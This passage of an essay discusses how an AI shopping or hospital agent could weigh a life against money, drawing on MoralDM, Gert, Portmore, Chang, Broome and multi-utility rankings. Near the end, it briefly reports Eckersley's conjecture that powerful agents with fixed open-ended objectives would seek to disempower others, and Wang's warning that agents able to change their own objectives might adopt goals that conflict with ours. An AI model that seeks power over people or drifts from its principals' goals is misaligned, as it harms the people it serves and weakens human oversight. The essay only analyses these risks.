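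The published formula doesn't give this result. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, which is more than 1 × 900, so the totals aren't close. They would be close if the program dropped the minus sign before subtracting, since 900 − 900 = 0. But then they would also be close at *k* = 0, whereas Dehghani and colleagues say that without a sacred value they would be far apart.

Ignoring the signs is also hard to defend as a way of comparing value, because it treats a net gain of 900 lives as close to a net loss of 900. Comparing sizes alone does make sense for two losses, such as 10 deaths and 1,000 deaths. Ratios like |*A*/*B*| also require a true zero, which an interval scale lacks. On such a scale one may add 1,000 to both utilities, which makes them 1,900 and 100. Their difference is still 1,800, but this is now less than 1 × 1,900, so at *k* = 1 the totals become close without any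 change in the facts.

MoralDM matched participants' choices in all eight dilemmas that Dehghani and colleagues took from two psychological studies. The researchers chose dilemmas in which ordinary utility theories fail to predict people's answers, so the test can't show whether the program can identify when quantity should matter. They also tested a part of the program that copies its answers from similar dilemmas it has already solved. With more stored dilemmas, this part gave more correct answers. Its share of wrong answers also rose, from 18 to 25 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

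MoralDM can usefully describe people who refuse to trade lives, even if its arithmetic is a poor guide to what is right. It would be a risky model for the shopping agent because it compares total utilities rather than individual claims. If discounts add up, enough of them will exceed the value of a life by orders of magnitude, and the program's rules then choose the higher total even though a sacred value is at stake. Voorhoeve's procedure discards the discounts before adding anything up, so their number makes no difference.

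## Moral value and personal advantage

Most people accept that a person may spend their own money on avoiding paraplegia instead of on saving a stranger's life, and Voorhoeve's test for which claims count relies on this permission. A calculation that only adds up value can't account for the permission, because the total doesn't depend on whose money pays for the rescue.

The shopping case involves the owner's money and a stranger's life. The discount could matter as a small gain in someone's welfare, as a reason of self-interest for the owner, or as an instruction the agent has to carry out. The difference between these is much easier to see when the discount is 20,000 euros off a car than when it is 20 euros.

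### Comparing welfare between people

If the discount counts only as welfare, the owner's gain matters as much as an equal gain to anyone else. The agent therefore needs a common unit for the owner's and the stranger's welfare. We can use gambles to construct a separate scale for each person. Suppose the owner gains 1 from the discount on one scale, and the stranger gains 1,000,000 from surviving on the other. Let λ be the number of the stranger's units that equal one of the owner's. Saving the stranger adds more welfare if λ is below a million. The two scales don't need a common zero, because raising all of one person's utilities by the same amount raises every option's total equally.

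Harsanyi thought we could estimate λ by imagining ourselves in other people's places. We ask whether we would rather be the owner or the stranger, taking on that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi argued that differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. On this view, λ is a fact about people, even if we rarely know enough to be sure of it. Critics reply that well-informed people could still disagree about whom they would rather be, and that their preferences might reflect something other than welfare. For example, someone might choose to be a miserable genius without thinking that the genius is better off.

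Sen pointed out in 1970 that we can make many judgements without an exact λ. His example was Nero, who supposedly played the fiddle while Rome burned. If we couldn't compare people's welfare at all, we could multiply Nero's utilities by a number large enough to make his pleasure exceed everyone else's suffering. Anyone who thinks Rome's total welfare fell must rule out some values of λ, but doesn't have to choose one. Sen called this *partial comparability*.

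Suppose λ could be anything from 0.1 to 10, and discounts for different shoppers add up. Then for every value of λ in that range, the stranger's life outweighs fewer than 100,000 discounts, and more than 10 million discounts outweigh the life. Between those limits the answer depends on λ, and there may be no fact about which total is higher.

The answer in the case of the car is the same across this wide range. Even if losing 20,000 euros is 5,000 times as bad for the owner as losing 20 euros, the stranger's survival adds at least 20 times as much welfare as keeping the money would. An agent that maximises welfare would give up the owner's 20,000 euros to save the stranger, and would do the same for the next one.

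Many people would call that sacrifice admirable but not obligatory. Portmore cites such demands as a reason to abandon utilitarianism in *Précis*, a summary of the book *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). A utilitarian parent would have to sacrifice their child's life for even the smallest increase in the total good. Portmore thinks nobody has sufficient reason to do this, because people have strong reasons to favour themselves and those they love.

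### Morality and self-interest as separate standards

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found that he could not explain such reasons away. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it is reasonable to aim at the greatest good of everyone, and equally reasonable to aim at one's own. The two aims usually recommend similar conduct, but Sidgwick could not prove that they always do without assuming something like a God who rewards duty. He concluded that when they clearly conflict, reason does not settle the matter and people act on whichever impulse is stronger. Skorupski (2001) rejects this view and treats prudence as one of many warranted principles, any of which can give way to others.

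David Copp goes further than Sidgwick. In *The Ring of Gyges* (1997), he argues that neither morality nor self-interest overrides the other. When they conflict, on his view, there is something a person morally ought to do and something they ought to do for their own sake, but "there is no fact as to what a person ought simpliciter to do". Such a fact would require a higher standard that ranks the two. If that standard is supreme only by its own criteria, it has no special authority, since morality and self-interest are each supreme by theirs. If it is supreme by some further criterion, the same question arises about that criterion.

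Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, illustrates the idea with Beethoven's switch from a minor to a major key near the end of a string quartet. The switch may have made sense aesthetically, but not financially if it made the music harder to sell, and not rationally if a powerful man had threatened to kill Beethoven for it. Copp sees no need to say, in addition, whether it made sense overall.

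In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker argues that we should stop looking for an overall answer to what someone *really* ought to do when morality and prudence conflict. Suppose someone morally ought to give money to charity but prudentially ought to invest it. Baker argues that the only coherent way to understand the question of what they really ought to do would commit us to absurd views about how to act.

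If Copp and Baker are right, no single scale can correctly combine the moral value of saving the stranger's life with the owner's personal advantage. Moral value could still have its own scale, on which the discount counts as welfare, and personal advantage could have another.

#### Chang's case for weighing them together

Ruth Chang argues that we can weigh morality and self-interest together. She starts with cases where one matters a lot and the other very little. Suppose someone can save a drowning child but would get their clothes wet. It seems inadequate to say only that they morally ought to save the child and prudentially ought to stay dry, because they just plain ought to save the child. Chang concludes that a more comprehensive value, even if it has no name, includes both considerations, and that we judge the rescue better in terms of that value.

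Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, credits Matthias Sagdahl with a reply that Copp's allies can give. A policy of letting people die to keep one's clothes dry would be bad for almost anyone who followed it. Morality and self-interest therefore both favour the rescue, and "you just plain ought to" may mean only that every relevant standard agrees. We can stipulate that nobody will find out and that the bystander will feel no guilt, but our intuitions may not adjust to such an unusual case.

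Sagdahl also considers someone who must pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die. Here self-interest does oppose paying, and Sagdahl suggests that either choice may be rationally acceptable. Case asks about a price of only $3,000. It is hard to believe that keeping the money would then be as reasonable as paying, even if the sum is too large for self-interest to favour paying it. Sagdahl's explanation therefore works best for wet clothes and 20-euro discounts, and Chang's works better when the sacrifice is larger but still small compared with the lives at stake.

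#### When both standards agree

Case's own argument avoids conflicts between morality and self-interest. In the story from Plato's *Republic* that Copp retells, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seize the throne. Case adds an option in which the kingdom picks its next ruler by a magic contest, which Gyges could easily win. Winning the contest is as good for Gyges as seizing the throne, and morally as good as staying a shepherd. Surely he ought to enter, but morality gives him no reason to prefer the contest to staying a shepherd, and self-interest gives him no reason to prefer it to seizing the throne. Case infers that the "ought" must belong to a standard that covers both morality and self-interest.

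Case also asks why morality and self-interest count as sources of reasons when the constitution of a society of satanic grave robbers does not. Copp answers that standards like morality help people solve problems they face in living together. Case doubts that Copp can say which problems matter without relying on one of the competing standards, or on the overall standard that Copp rejects. The same question applies to a shopping agent's reward for collecting discounts, since programming a goal into a machine doesn't make the goal worth pursuing.

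These arguments support different parts of the ranking of the shopping agent's four outcomes. Case's argument puts "both" above the other three and "neither" below them, because "both" is at least as good by either standard and "neither" is at least as bad. Only Chang's argument ranks "life only" above "discount only", because it puts a large moral good above a trivial personal one. Neither argument implies that the life is worth any particular number of discounts.

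### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

An owner may be permitted either to keep 20,000 euros or to give them up, but this is hard to represent if each reason has a single weight. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes a simple model based on a pair of scales, with reasons for an act in one pan and reasons against it in the other. The act is obligatory if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional only if the two pans balance exactly.

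On this model, if giving up 20,000 euros to save a life is optional, then giving up 20,001 euros is forbidden and giving up 19,999 is obligatory. Nobody thinks a single euro makes that much difference. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from cases with known verdicts, using a genetic algorithm, a search method inspired by natural selection. If those cases included optional rescues at 10,000 and at 20,000 euros, the model could fit both verdicts only if it gave the two sums the same weight.

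Gert (2003), in *Requiring and justifying*, argues that this kind of problem affects single-strength views in general, because they commit us either to implausible claims about which reasons are roughly equal in strength or to claims that violate transitivity. Gert instead gives every reason two strengths. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Gert's book *Brute Rationality*, a reason's *justifying* strength can make an otherwise irrational act rationally permissible, and its *requiring* strength can make an act rationally required. Even a very strong justification for an act does not by itself imply that one has to do it.

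Gert thinks that reasons to help others can justify enormous sacrifices but do little or nothing to rationally require them. Immoral behaviour is therefore not always irrational, and neither is giving up a great deal for someone else. An act is permitted if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons for the alternative have requiring strength.

In the rescue case, let each euro have a justifying strength of 1 and a requiring strength of 1, since throwing money away for nothing is irrational. Let saving a life have a justifying strength of 1,000,000 and no requiring strength. These numbers cover rational permission, which is Gert's subject. We can use the same structure for *moral* permission by changing two of them. Each euro's requiring strength falls to 0, because keeping one's own money is not a moral duty, and the requiring strength of saving a life rises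 to 5,000.

| Kind of permission | Sum | Justification for saving, against requirement to keep | Justification for keeping, against requirement to save | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 20 euros | 1,000,000 against 20 | 20 against 0 | Both |
| Rational | 20,000 euros | 1,000,000 against 20,000 | 20,000 against 0 | Both |
| Moral | 20 euros | 1,000,000 against 0 | 20 against 5,000 | Saving only |
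| Moral | 20,000 euros | 1,000,000 against 0 | 20,000 against 5,000 | Both |

Someone who keeps 20 euros and lets a stranger die acts wrongly but not irrationally. If saving the stranger would cost 20,000 euros, they may morally keep the money or save the stranger, and one more euro doesn't change that.

The moral version sets two monetary limits for saving a life. Saving a life obliges a person to give up sums below 5,000 euros and, in Gert's rational version, justifies giving up as much as 1,000,000. A single utility number can't express both limits, so an agent that receives only one number can't distinguish between them. But using two numbers means a designer has to justify both. Critics of Gert object that nothing independent explains why a reason should be so much stronger in justifying a sacrifice than in requiring one. The 5,000 used here rests only on a judgement about how much people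 have to sacrifice.

### Portmore's two rankings

Portmore explains optional sacrifices with two rankings of acts instead of two strengths of reasons. The first ranks acts by how much moral reason a person has to do them, and the second by how much reason the person has overall, including reasons of self-interest. An act is morally permissible if and only if no available alternative ranks higher on both.

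Suppose someone must choose between keeping 20 euros and saving a stranger's life. They have more moral reason to save the life and, on any view that Portmore would accept, more reason overall, so keeping the money is wrong. If the sum is 20,000 euros, they still have more moral reason to save the life, but they may have more reason overall to keep the money. If so, neither act ranks higher on both measures, and both are permissible. Portmore gives a less extreme example, in which someone has one dose of painkillers and can treat either their own bad headache or a stranger's mild one. They have more moral reason to help the stranger and more reason overall to help themselves, so they may do either.

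The rule makes expensive rescues optional, but it can also forbid some of them. Suppose 20,000 euros could save either one stranger or two. Saving two ranks highest morally, and we can assume keeping the money ranks highest overall. Saving only one ranks below saving two in both rankings, so the owner may keep the money or save two people, but may not spend it to save just one. A single score that permits only the top-scoring options could give this result only if keeping the money and saving two tied exactly, and an extra euro would break the tie.

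#### Can wrongdoing be reasonable?

Gert and Portmore agree that the owner should give up 20 euros, but they disagree about an owner who refuses. Portmore believes that everyone always has decisive reason to do what morality requires. Portmore argues that we blame people only if they can respond to reasons, and that someone who responded to reasons perfectly could still do anything they had sufficient reason to do. If people could have sufficient reason to act wrongly, the ability that makes them open to blame could lead them to do something blameworthy, which Portmore finds very strange.

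Gert's counterexample is a student who cheats in the last exam of their degree because they would otherwise have to enrol for another semester. This is wrong, but Gert doesn't think the student is rationally required to be honest. Portmore admits that their intuitions conflict here. Portmore can imagine having sufficient reason to cheat if the alternative were disastrous, but cheating would then also seem permissible.

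Gert's view seems more natural for a callous owner, whom we would normally call selfish rather than confused. Portmore's view better explains why we think such an owner has made the wrong choice overall, not just failed to meet a moral standard they could reasonably ignore.

Portmore's view has trouble with the generous owner. If there is more reason overall to keep the 20,000 euros, someone who gives them up to save a life does what they have less reason to do, which is an odd description of a hero. Portmore suggests looking at a person's conduct over time. The test may then be whether they strike a reasonable balance between helping others and looking after themselves, and a person could do so whether they keep the money today or give it up. Gert (2014), in *Perform a Justified Option*, still objects to explaining the wide range of reasonable choices by a theory on which people should do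 what they have most reason to do.

Copp's doubts apply to both proposals, because each needs some way of comparing moral reasons with self-interest, even though each keeps them apart when determining what a person *has* to do. Portmore's overall ranking already combines the two kinds of reason, and Gert's rule compares their strengths.

### Separating the standards in a learning agent

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what it would take to call a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory studies what morality, prudence and other standards have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that an ordinary reward function can represent self-interest, because it determines which policies are better or worse for reaching the agent's goal. Morality needs a separate reward function. A policy can then be the best way to reach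 the goal but morally bad, just as a person's most profitable option can be wrong.

Knoks and Slavkovik use this idea to criticise an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues with the video game *Pac-Man*. The designers wanted a player that would do well without eating ghosts. They inferred a second set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. At each moment, an algorithm chose between a policy trained on these rewards and one trained on the game's ordinary points. The inferred rewards penalised eating ghosts but also rewarded eating dots, which is how one wins the game. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this mixes moral constraints with success in the game, and so leaves no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral.

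An observer with a moral standard can still judge the behaviour by checking whether the player ate any ghosts, however the designers trained it, so this claim goes too far if it means nobody can. But the mixture makes it harder to tell whether the player avoided a ghost for moral reasons or because chasing it would have meant losing points, and that matters when the game changes.

A purely moral reward function doesn't guarantee sensible morality either. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss another design, by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask before acting. In one of the two possible situations, killing three people earns a reward of 3 from what the designers call the "true ethical utility function", so killing them is the morally best act under that function. The function covers only morality, since acting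 morally is the agent's only goal, but it has no credible grounding.

#### Achievement as an ethical value

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose agents have several reward functions in strict order of priority. Unlike a single reward, several functions can show that an act is good in one respect and bad in another, as when going for a run is good for someone's health but unpleasant.

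The first of their two criticisms is that the fixed order makes one value more important than another in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but keeping a promise can matter more than a small benefit to someone's welfare. An order that always puts welfare first can't allow for the second case.

The other criticism concerns "achievement", the agent's own objective, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count among the ethical values. Knoks and Slavkovik think it belongs with self-interest. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose the most effective of the morally best policies. But if it can rank higher, the agent will sometimes accept a morally worse policy to reach its own goal. For example, a shopping agent that ranked discounts above courtesy would push past other customers to reach the till in time.

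The strength of this criticism depends on who benefits from the agent's goal. The hospital robot of Grandi and colleagues gives priority to an urgent delivery of blood. The delivery is the robot's task, but it benefits a patient, so ranking it highly is a moral judgement about whose needs come first. A car's goal of finishing its journey may likewise represent its passenger's interest in arriving. A designer should therefore find out who gains from the agent's success before deciding where achievement belongs. If "achievement" stands for a company's profit or a test score, Knoks and Slavkovik are right to keep it out of the ethical ordering.

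### Whose advantage the agent may protect

Textbooks often describe a learning agent as maximising its own reward, and Knoks and Slavkovik treat this reward as the agent's self-interest only "for illustrative purposes". The reward is not literally the agent's self-interest. If a programmer reversed its sign, the agent would start avoiding discounts, but discounts would not become bad for it. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers tend to rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but they don't show whether it has any wellbeing. If an artificial agent could suffer or flourish, its losses would count as losses of welfare and it might be entitled to favour itself, but nothing in the shopping agent's design suggests that it can.

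The only personal advantage at stake is then the owner's, and it reaches the agent as an instruction. An instruction to collect the discount gives the agent a reason to collect it, much as the promise to meet a friend for dinner gives a reason to go. That reason remains when something more important comes up. Knoks and Slavkovik note that the person who saves the drowning child may still feel they should apologise to the friend. Similarly, the agent should tell its owner why it missed the offer.

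The owner's instruction can't give the agent more freedom than the owner has. Someone who would have to give up 20 euros to save a stranger can't avoid this duty by sending a robot to the shop. On Portmore's view and the moral version of Gert's, the agent should stop for the stranger even if the owner has told it never to miss an offer.

The offer of 20,000 euros off a car is more difficult. If the owner were there, both choices would be permissible, and the owner could decide whether to be generous. The agent can't make that sacrifice, because the money isn't its own. Giving up the money without asking imposes a sacrifice on the owner that morality left optional, while keeping it relies on a permission that the owner might not have wanted to use. When there is no time to ask, the argument for helping is that the owner can recover from losing the money, but the stranger can't recover from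 being left to die. That argument supports helping as the default when the agent doesn't know its owner's wishes, but it doesn't show that an owner who had clearly chosen to keep the 20,000 euros would be doing anything wrong.

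## When neither option is better

A designer who can't find a common unit for lives and money can still rank them, just as someone can prefer oatmeal to cereal without being able to say by how much. Chang calls this a platitude of economics and measurement theory in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on incommensurable values. A life and a discount can be ranked, though some other pairs of options may be impossible to rank at all.

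### A great good against a trivial one

Chang argues that two goods can differ in kind and still be comparable. People who doubt that two goods can be ranked often point to such differences. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, worked in such different fields that neither seems to have been more creative than the other. Chang responds by comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between music and visual art does not by itself make comparison impossible.

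The same argument works for health and money. Saving a life is an enormous health benefit, and 20 euros is a trivial sum. If the difference between health and money ruled out comparison, it would rule out this one too, yet almost everyone ranks saving the life higher. Money can also rank higher, since paying off a thousand families' debts is better than curing one mild headache.

Chang also holds that things can be compared only in some particular respect. Oranges, for instance, are better than apples for preventing scurvy. The shopping agent can compare outcomes by how good each is as a whole. Someone who shares Copp's doubts about weighing morality against self-interest can still use this standard by counting the discount as a small gain in the owner's welfare.

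Joseph Raz has a different reason for refusing some comparisons. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger offers someone a lot of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks the indignation partly reflects a belief that companionship and money are incomparable, and that people without this belief are not capable of companionship. One might similarly think that respecting people involves refusing to compare their lives with money. But Raz denies that companionship is worth more than money, because if it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If a life and a discount were incomparable in this way, choosing the discount wouldn't be against reason either. People who refuse to put a price on life usually believe that the life is worth more, so Raz's account doesn't fit them.

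### The small-improvement argument

Ranking is much harder when both goods are important. Suppose a hospital has enough staff tonight either to save one dying patient or to save the sight of eight others. Many people would think neither option is better. They might then call the two equally good, but a well-known argument counts against this. Suppose that the hospital can also get 20 euros off the dying patient's drugs. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

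1. Saving the life is neither better nor worse than saving eight people's sight.
2. Saving the life with the discount is better than saving it without.
3. Saving the life with the discount is not better than saving eight people's sight.
4. Therefore, saving the life and saving eight people's sight are not equally good.

If the two options were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the 20-euro discount would determine which to choose. It seems absurd that a discount could determine whether eight people go blind. If the premises are true, the options are incomparable in the sense used so far. Raz applied the argument to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar arguments about preferences back to the 1950s.

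*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) uses the name "epistemicists" for people who think one option must be better, or the two equally good, even if we can't tell which. Two sacks of rice can feel equally heavy, and we still can't tell which is heavier after adding a grain to one. We shouldn't infer from this that their weights differ but neither is heavier.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The choice would still have seemed hard if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, so ignorance of the consequences doesn't fully explain the difficulty. He might still not have known how much each consequence mattered, which would fit epistemicism, a view Wang rejects but doesn't try to refute.

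### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers who accept that these cases involve more than ignorance disagree about what the small-improvement argument shows. Raz thinks the two options cannot be compared. On his view, some choices are unreasonable, such as leaving all nine patients untreated, and people simply choose among the rest.

Chang thinks Raz has overlooked a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", called *parity*. Someone who knew only "better" and "worse" would wrongly conclude that two equally good things couldn't be compared. Chang suspects that people who recognize only three relations make the same kind of mistake.

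To show that hard pairs are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, from a very bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. We can compare Mozart with the first sculptor. Such a small improvement can't make comparable things impossible to compare, so we can also compare Mozart with the next sculptor, and eventually with Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and they weren't equally creative, they must have been on a par.

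This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that apparent parity is really a product of vagueness. A parallel argument shows how reasoning by small steps can mislead. Mozart was more creative than the very bad sculptor, and a slight improvement can't make a sculptor Mozart's equal. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, which hardly anyone would accept on this basis. Chang argues separately that hard pairs are not borderline cases. According to Wang, Chang's test is that choosing arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. Wang disagrees, since tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems entirely appropriate.

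John Broome thinks that hard pairs are borderline cases. Just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that saving the life is better. In his main argument, Broome imagines changing one of the options gradually. Saving the life is better than saving one person from blindness, but saving a million people from blindness is better than saving the life. Between these extremes is a zone where the answer is unclear, and surely the zone has no sharp edges.

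Suppose the options in this zone are incomparable, so that it is false that either is better. At the lower edge, it is false that saving the sight is better, and neither true nor false that saving the life is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Saving the life would then be definitely better at the edge, which would make the edge sharp rather than vague. Broome concludes that the zone contains only vagueness.

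The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. A simpler argument for Broome's view is that everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague. If vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a fourth relation. Health officials can often leave open whether vagueness or a fourth relation explains these cases. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* uses a definition broad enough to cover a wide range of comparability problems, because in all of them neither option is determinately better.

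### Ranking with several utility functions

A *partial order* is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. It gives up completeness, one of the four axioms behind the standard gamble. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if the other standard axioms hold, one can represent such a ranking of lotteries with a *set* of utility functions. (They assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of outcomes meets.) For lotteries A and B,

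A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

One option is better than another if every utility function ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, neither is better.

Suppose the hospital's designer accepts two exchange rates. On one, a life is worth as much as five people's sight, and on the other, as much as ten people's. On both, saving one person's sight adds 100,000 to utility and a discount adds 1. We also assume additive independence, so that we can add up benefits.

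| Option | Utility if a life equals five people's sight | Utility if a life equals ten people's sight |
|---|---|---|
| Discount only | 1 | 1 |
| Life only | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life and discount | 500,001 | 1,000,001 |
| Eight people's sight | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Life and four people's sight | 900,000 | 1,400,000 |

At the first rate, saving eight people's sight ranks above saving the life, and the second rate reverses that order. Adding the discount changes neither ranking, as the small-improvement argument requires. A bigger improvement can settle the choice, since saving the life and four people's sight ranks above saving eight people's sight at both rates. The life also ranks far above the discount at both rates. An agent can therefore be unable to rank a life against eight people's sight and still have no doubt that a life ranks above a discount.

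The two rates also give the same ranking in most risky choices. On both, a rescue attempt is better than a guaranteed discount if its chance of success is above one in 500,000, and worse if the chance is below one in a million. The agent lacks a ranking only when the chance is between these limits. Adding a third rate, on which a life is worth 750,000 discounts, would change nothing, because its utility function is an average of the other two and ranks one option above another whenever they both do. The two functions therefore represent the whole range of rates between them.

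The designer still has to justify the range of rates. If the range included a rate at which a life was worth half a discount, the agent couldn't rank the life above the discount. But a designer who can't defend any exact rate may have good reasons to exclude that one.

The ranking also depends on how ties are treated. Saving the life and three people's sight has a utility of 800,000 at the first rate, the same as saving eight people's sight, and 1,300,000 at the second. The rule above therefore makes it the better option. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, studies rankings in which an option is better only if every function gives it a strictly higher utility. Under that rule, the two options would be unranked.

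Giving up completeness doesn't allow for strict priority. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a set of real-valued utility functions still requires a form of continuity, which strict priority violates.

The same set of functions can fit several accounts of hard choices. On Broome's view, each function could be one way of making "better" precise. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, hold that it is permissible to prefer either option in a hard pair, so each function describes one permissible ranking. For an epistemicist, only one function is correct, and the agent should weight each function by the probability that it is correct instead of waiting until all the functions rank the options the same way.

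#### Choosing an option that no other beats

An agent that must choose an option at least as good as every other would have no permitted choice in the hospital case, because neither treatment is at least as good as the other. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, under which the agent may choose any option as long as no other option is better. If the hospital can save the life, save eight people's sight, or do neither and get a discount, it may choose either of the first two but not the third.

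Chang objects that a choice is justified only if some comparison supports it. If the life and the eight people's sight were truly impossible to compare, the hospital couldn't justify saving either. That would be strange, and it is one reason Chang wants them to be on a par. Raz thinks either choice is justified because there are good reasons for both.

Caspar Hare raises a problem about risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide what each of two plans leads to:

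| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Life and discount | Eight people's sight and discount |
| Second | Eight people's sight | Life |

The first plan's expected utility is 1 higher on both utility functions, so the agent should choose it and get the discount. But however the coin lands, the first plan's result is not better than the second's. Hare thinks one should still choose the plan with the extra benefit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement on this. Using a set of utility functions commits a designer to Hare's view.

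### Being led to a worse outcome

An agent that may choose any option that no alternative beats can end up worse off through a series of permissible choices. Chang imagines someone who swaps a cup of hot tea for coffee, because neither tastes better, and then swaps the coffee for cooler tea, which is neither better nor worse than the coffee. The person ends up with a worse cup of tea than they started with.

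The hospital could make the same mistake. It plans to save the life and get the discount, then switches to saving eight people's sight. Before treatment starts, it switches back to the dying patient, but the discount is no longer available. If the supplier offers to restore the discount for 5 euros, paying is better than going without it. The hospital is then back at its original plan but 5 euros poorer, and it could repeat the cycle.

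The agent doesn't have to do this. Someone with circular preferences prefers every swap, but this agent is only permitted to make the first two. A designer would still want to prevent the full sequence, and can do so without an exact exchange rate by forbidding the agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the hospital has given up saving the life with the discount, it can't switch to saving the life without the discount, so it stays with the eight people's sight.

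Broome similarly thinks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who chooses a legal career over a musical one has also decided against any worse musical career. They may change their mind later if they reject their earlier choice, and ending up worse off than they could have been is not irrational in itself. Chang holds that people can commit to one of two options that are on a par, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to stick with that option.

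This reply makes the right choice depend on the past. Two hospitals with the same patients and the same options may have to act differently because one considered a discount earlier. That is reasonable if the earlier choice was a commitment, such as a promise to a patient's family, but odd if the timing was only a coincidence. The rule also needs reliable records. If one agent makes the first switch at night and another makes the second in the morning, neither breaks the rule unless it knows what the other turned down.

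### Machines that recognise hard choices

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) made an early case for machines that leave some options unranked. Eckersley argued from theorems in population ethics, which show that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain principles that most people find compelling. Together, these principles rank populations in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first. Eckersley concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about lives should not use objective functions that rank every option.

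A machine could avoid the circle by leaving some of its comparisons open, but it must leave at least two open, because transitivity would settle a single open one from the others. Alternatively, the machine could assign each comparison a probability of being correct. Whichever complete ranking is correct, at least one comparison in the circle is wrong, so the comparisons' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. With *n* comparisons, at least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more. In Norcross's circle of one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches, the machine must give at least one of the three comparisons a one-in-three chance or more of being wrong.

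These theorems give us no reason to doubt that saving a life is better than getting a discount. They apply to sets of judgements that can't all be true. In a chain of harms that runs from a death to a lost discount, the machine can keep the judgement that the death is worse and leave other judgements in the chain undecided.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them would almost always try to disempower others, but that agents with uncertain objectives would disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove either conjecture, and there is reason to doubt the second. Power is useful for many purposes, so utility functions that rank almost everything else differently could all rank having more power as better.

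More recently, Wang argued that existing AI agents can't identify hard choices. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always finds a winner or a tie. Another method, *Pareto optimisation*, discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the shopping agent treats lives and money as separate objectives, this method keeps both "life only" and "discount only", just as it would keep both of the hospital's treatments. It therefore can't distinguish the easy choice from the hard one, a problem Wang illustrates with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

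Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the agent identifies the choice as hard. This is close to the rule of Dubra and colleagues, and it would work for the two exchange rates in the hospital case. But Wang offers it as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is technically feasible.

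A language model can describe a choice as hard, but Wang doubts that data about people's choices could teach it to do so reliably. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over, and the data would look the same in each case. Improving one option slightly and asking again would help to interpret answers such as GPT-4o's "No preference" between countries. If the model still had no preference, it was not treating the two as equally good, though it may have been uncertain which was better.

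#### Asking people to decide

In a 2024 essay that Wang criticises, Chang proposed that machines that recognise a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang replies that this is often impractical, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous and pointless. Choosing at random is quick, but it seems inappropriate when the stakes are high. People sometimes resolve a hard choice by reconsidering what they care about most. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents change their objectives in a similar way, and warns that agents that could do this might adopt goals that conflict with ours.

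People can also make the decision in advance. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel. Wider sharing gives sicker patients better access but increases transport time and medical risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and identified those that no other policy beat on every measure, but left the final choice to policymakers. Once they choose a policy, a program can rank the patients for each liver without asking a person to decide.

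The shopping agent would rarely need to ask its owner to choose. With the two exchange rates above, it would be unsure only when a rescue's chance of success is between one in a million and one in 500,000. The owner may also be the wrong person to ask, because they would get the 20 euros.
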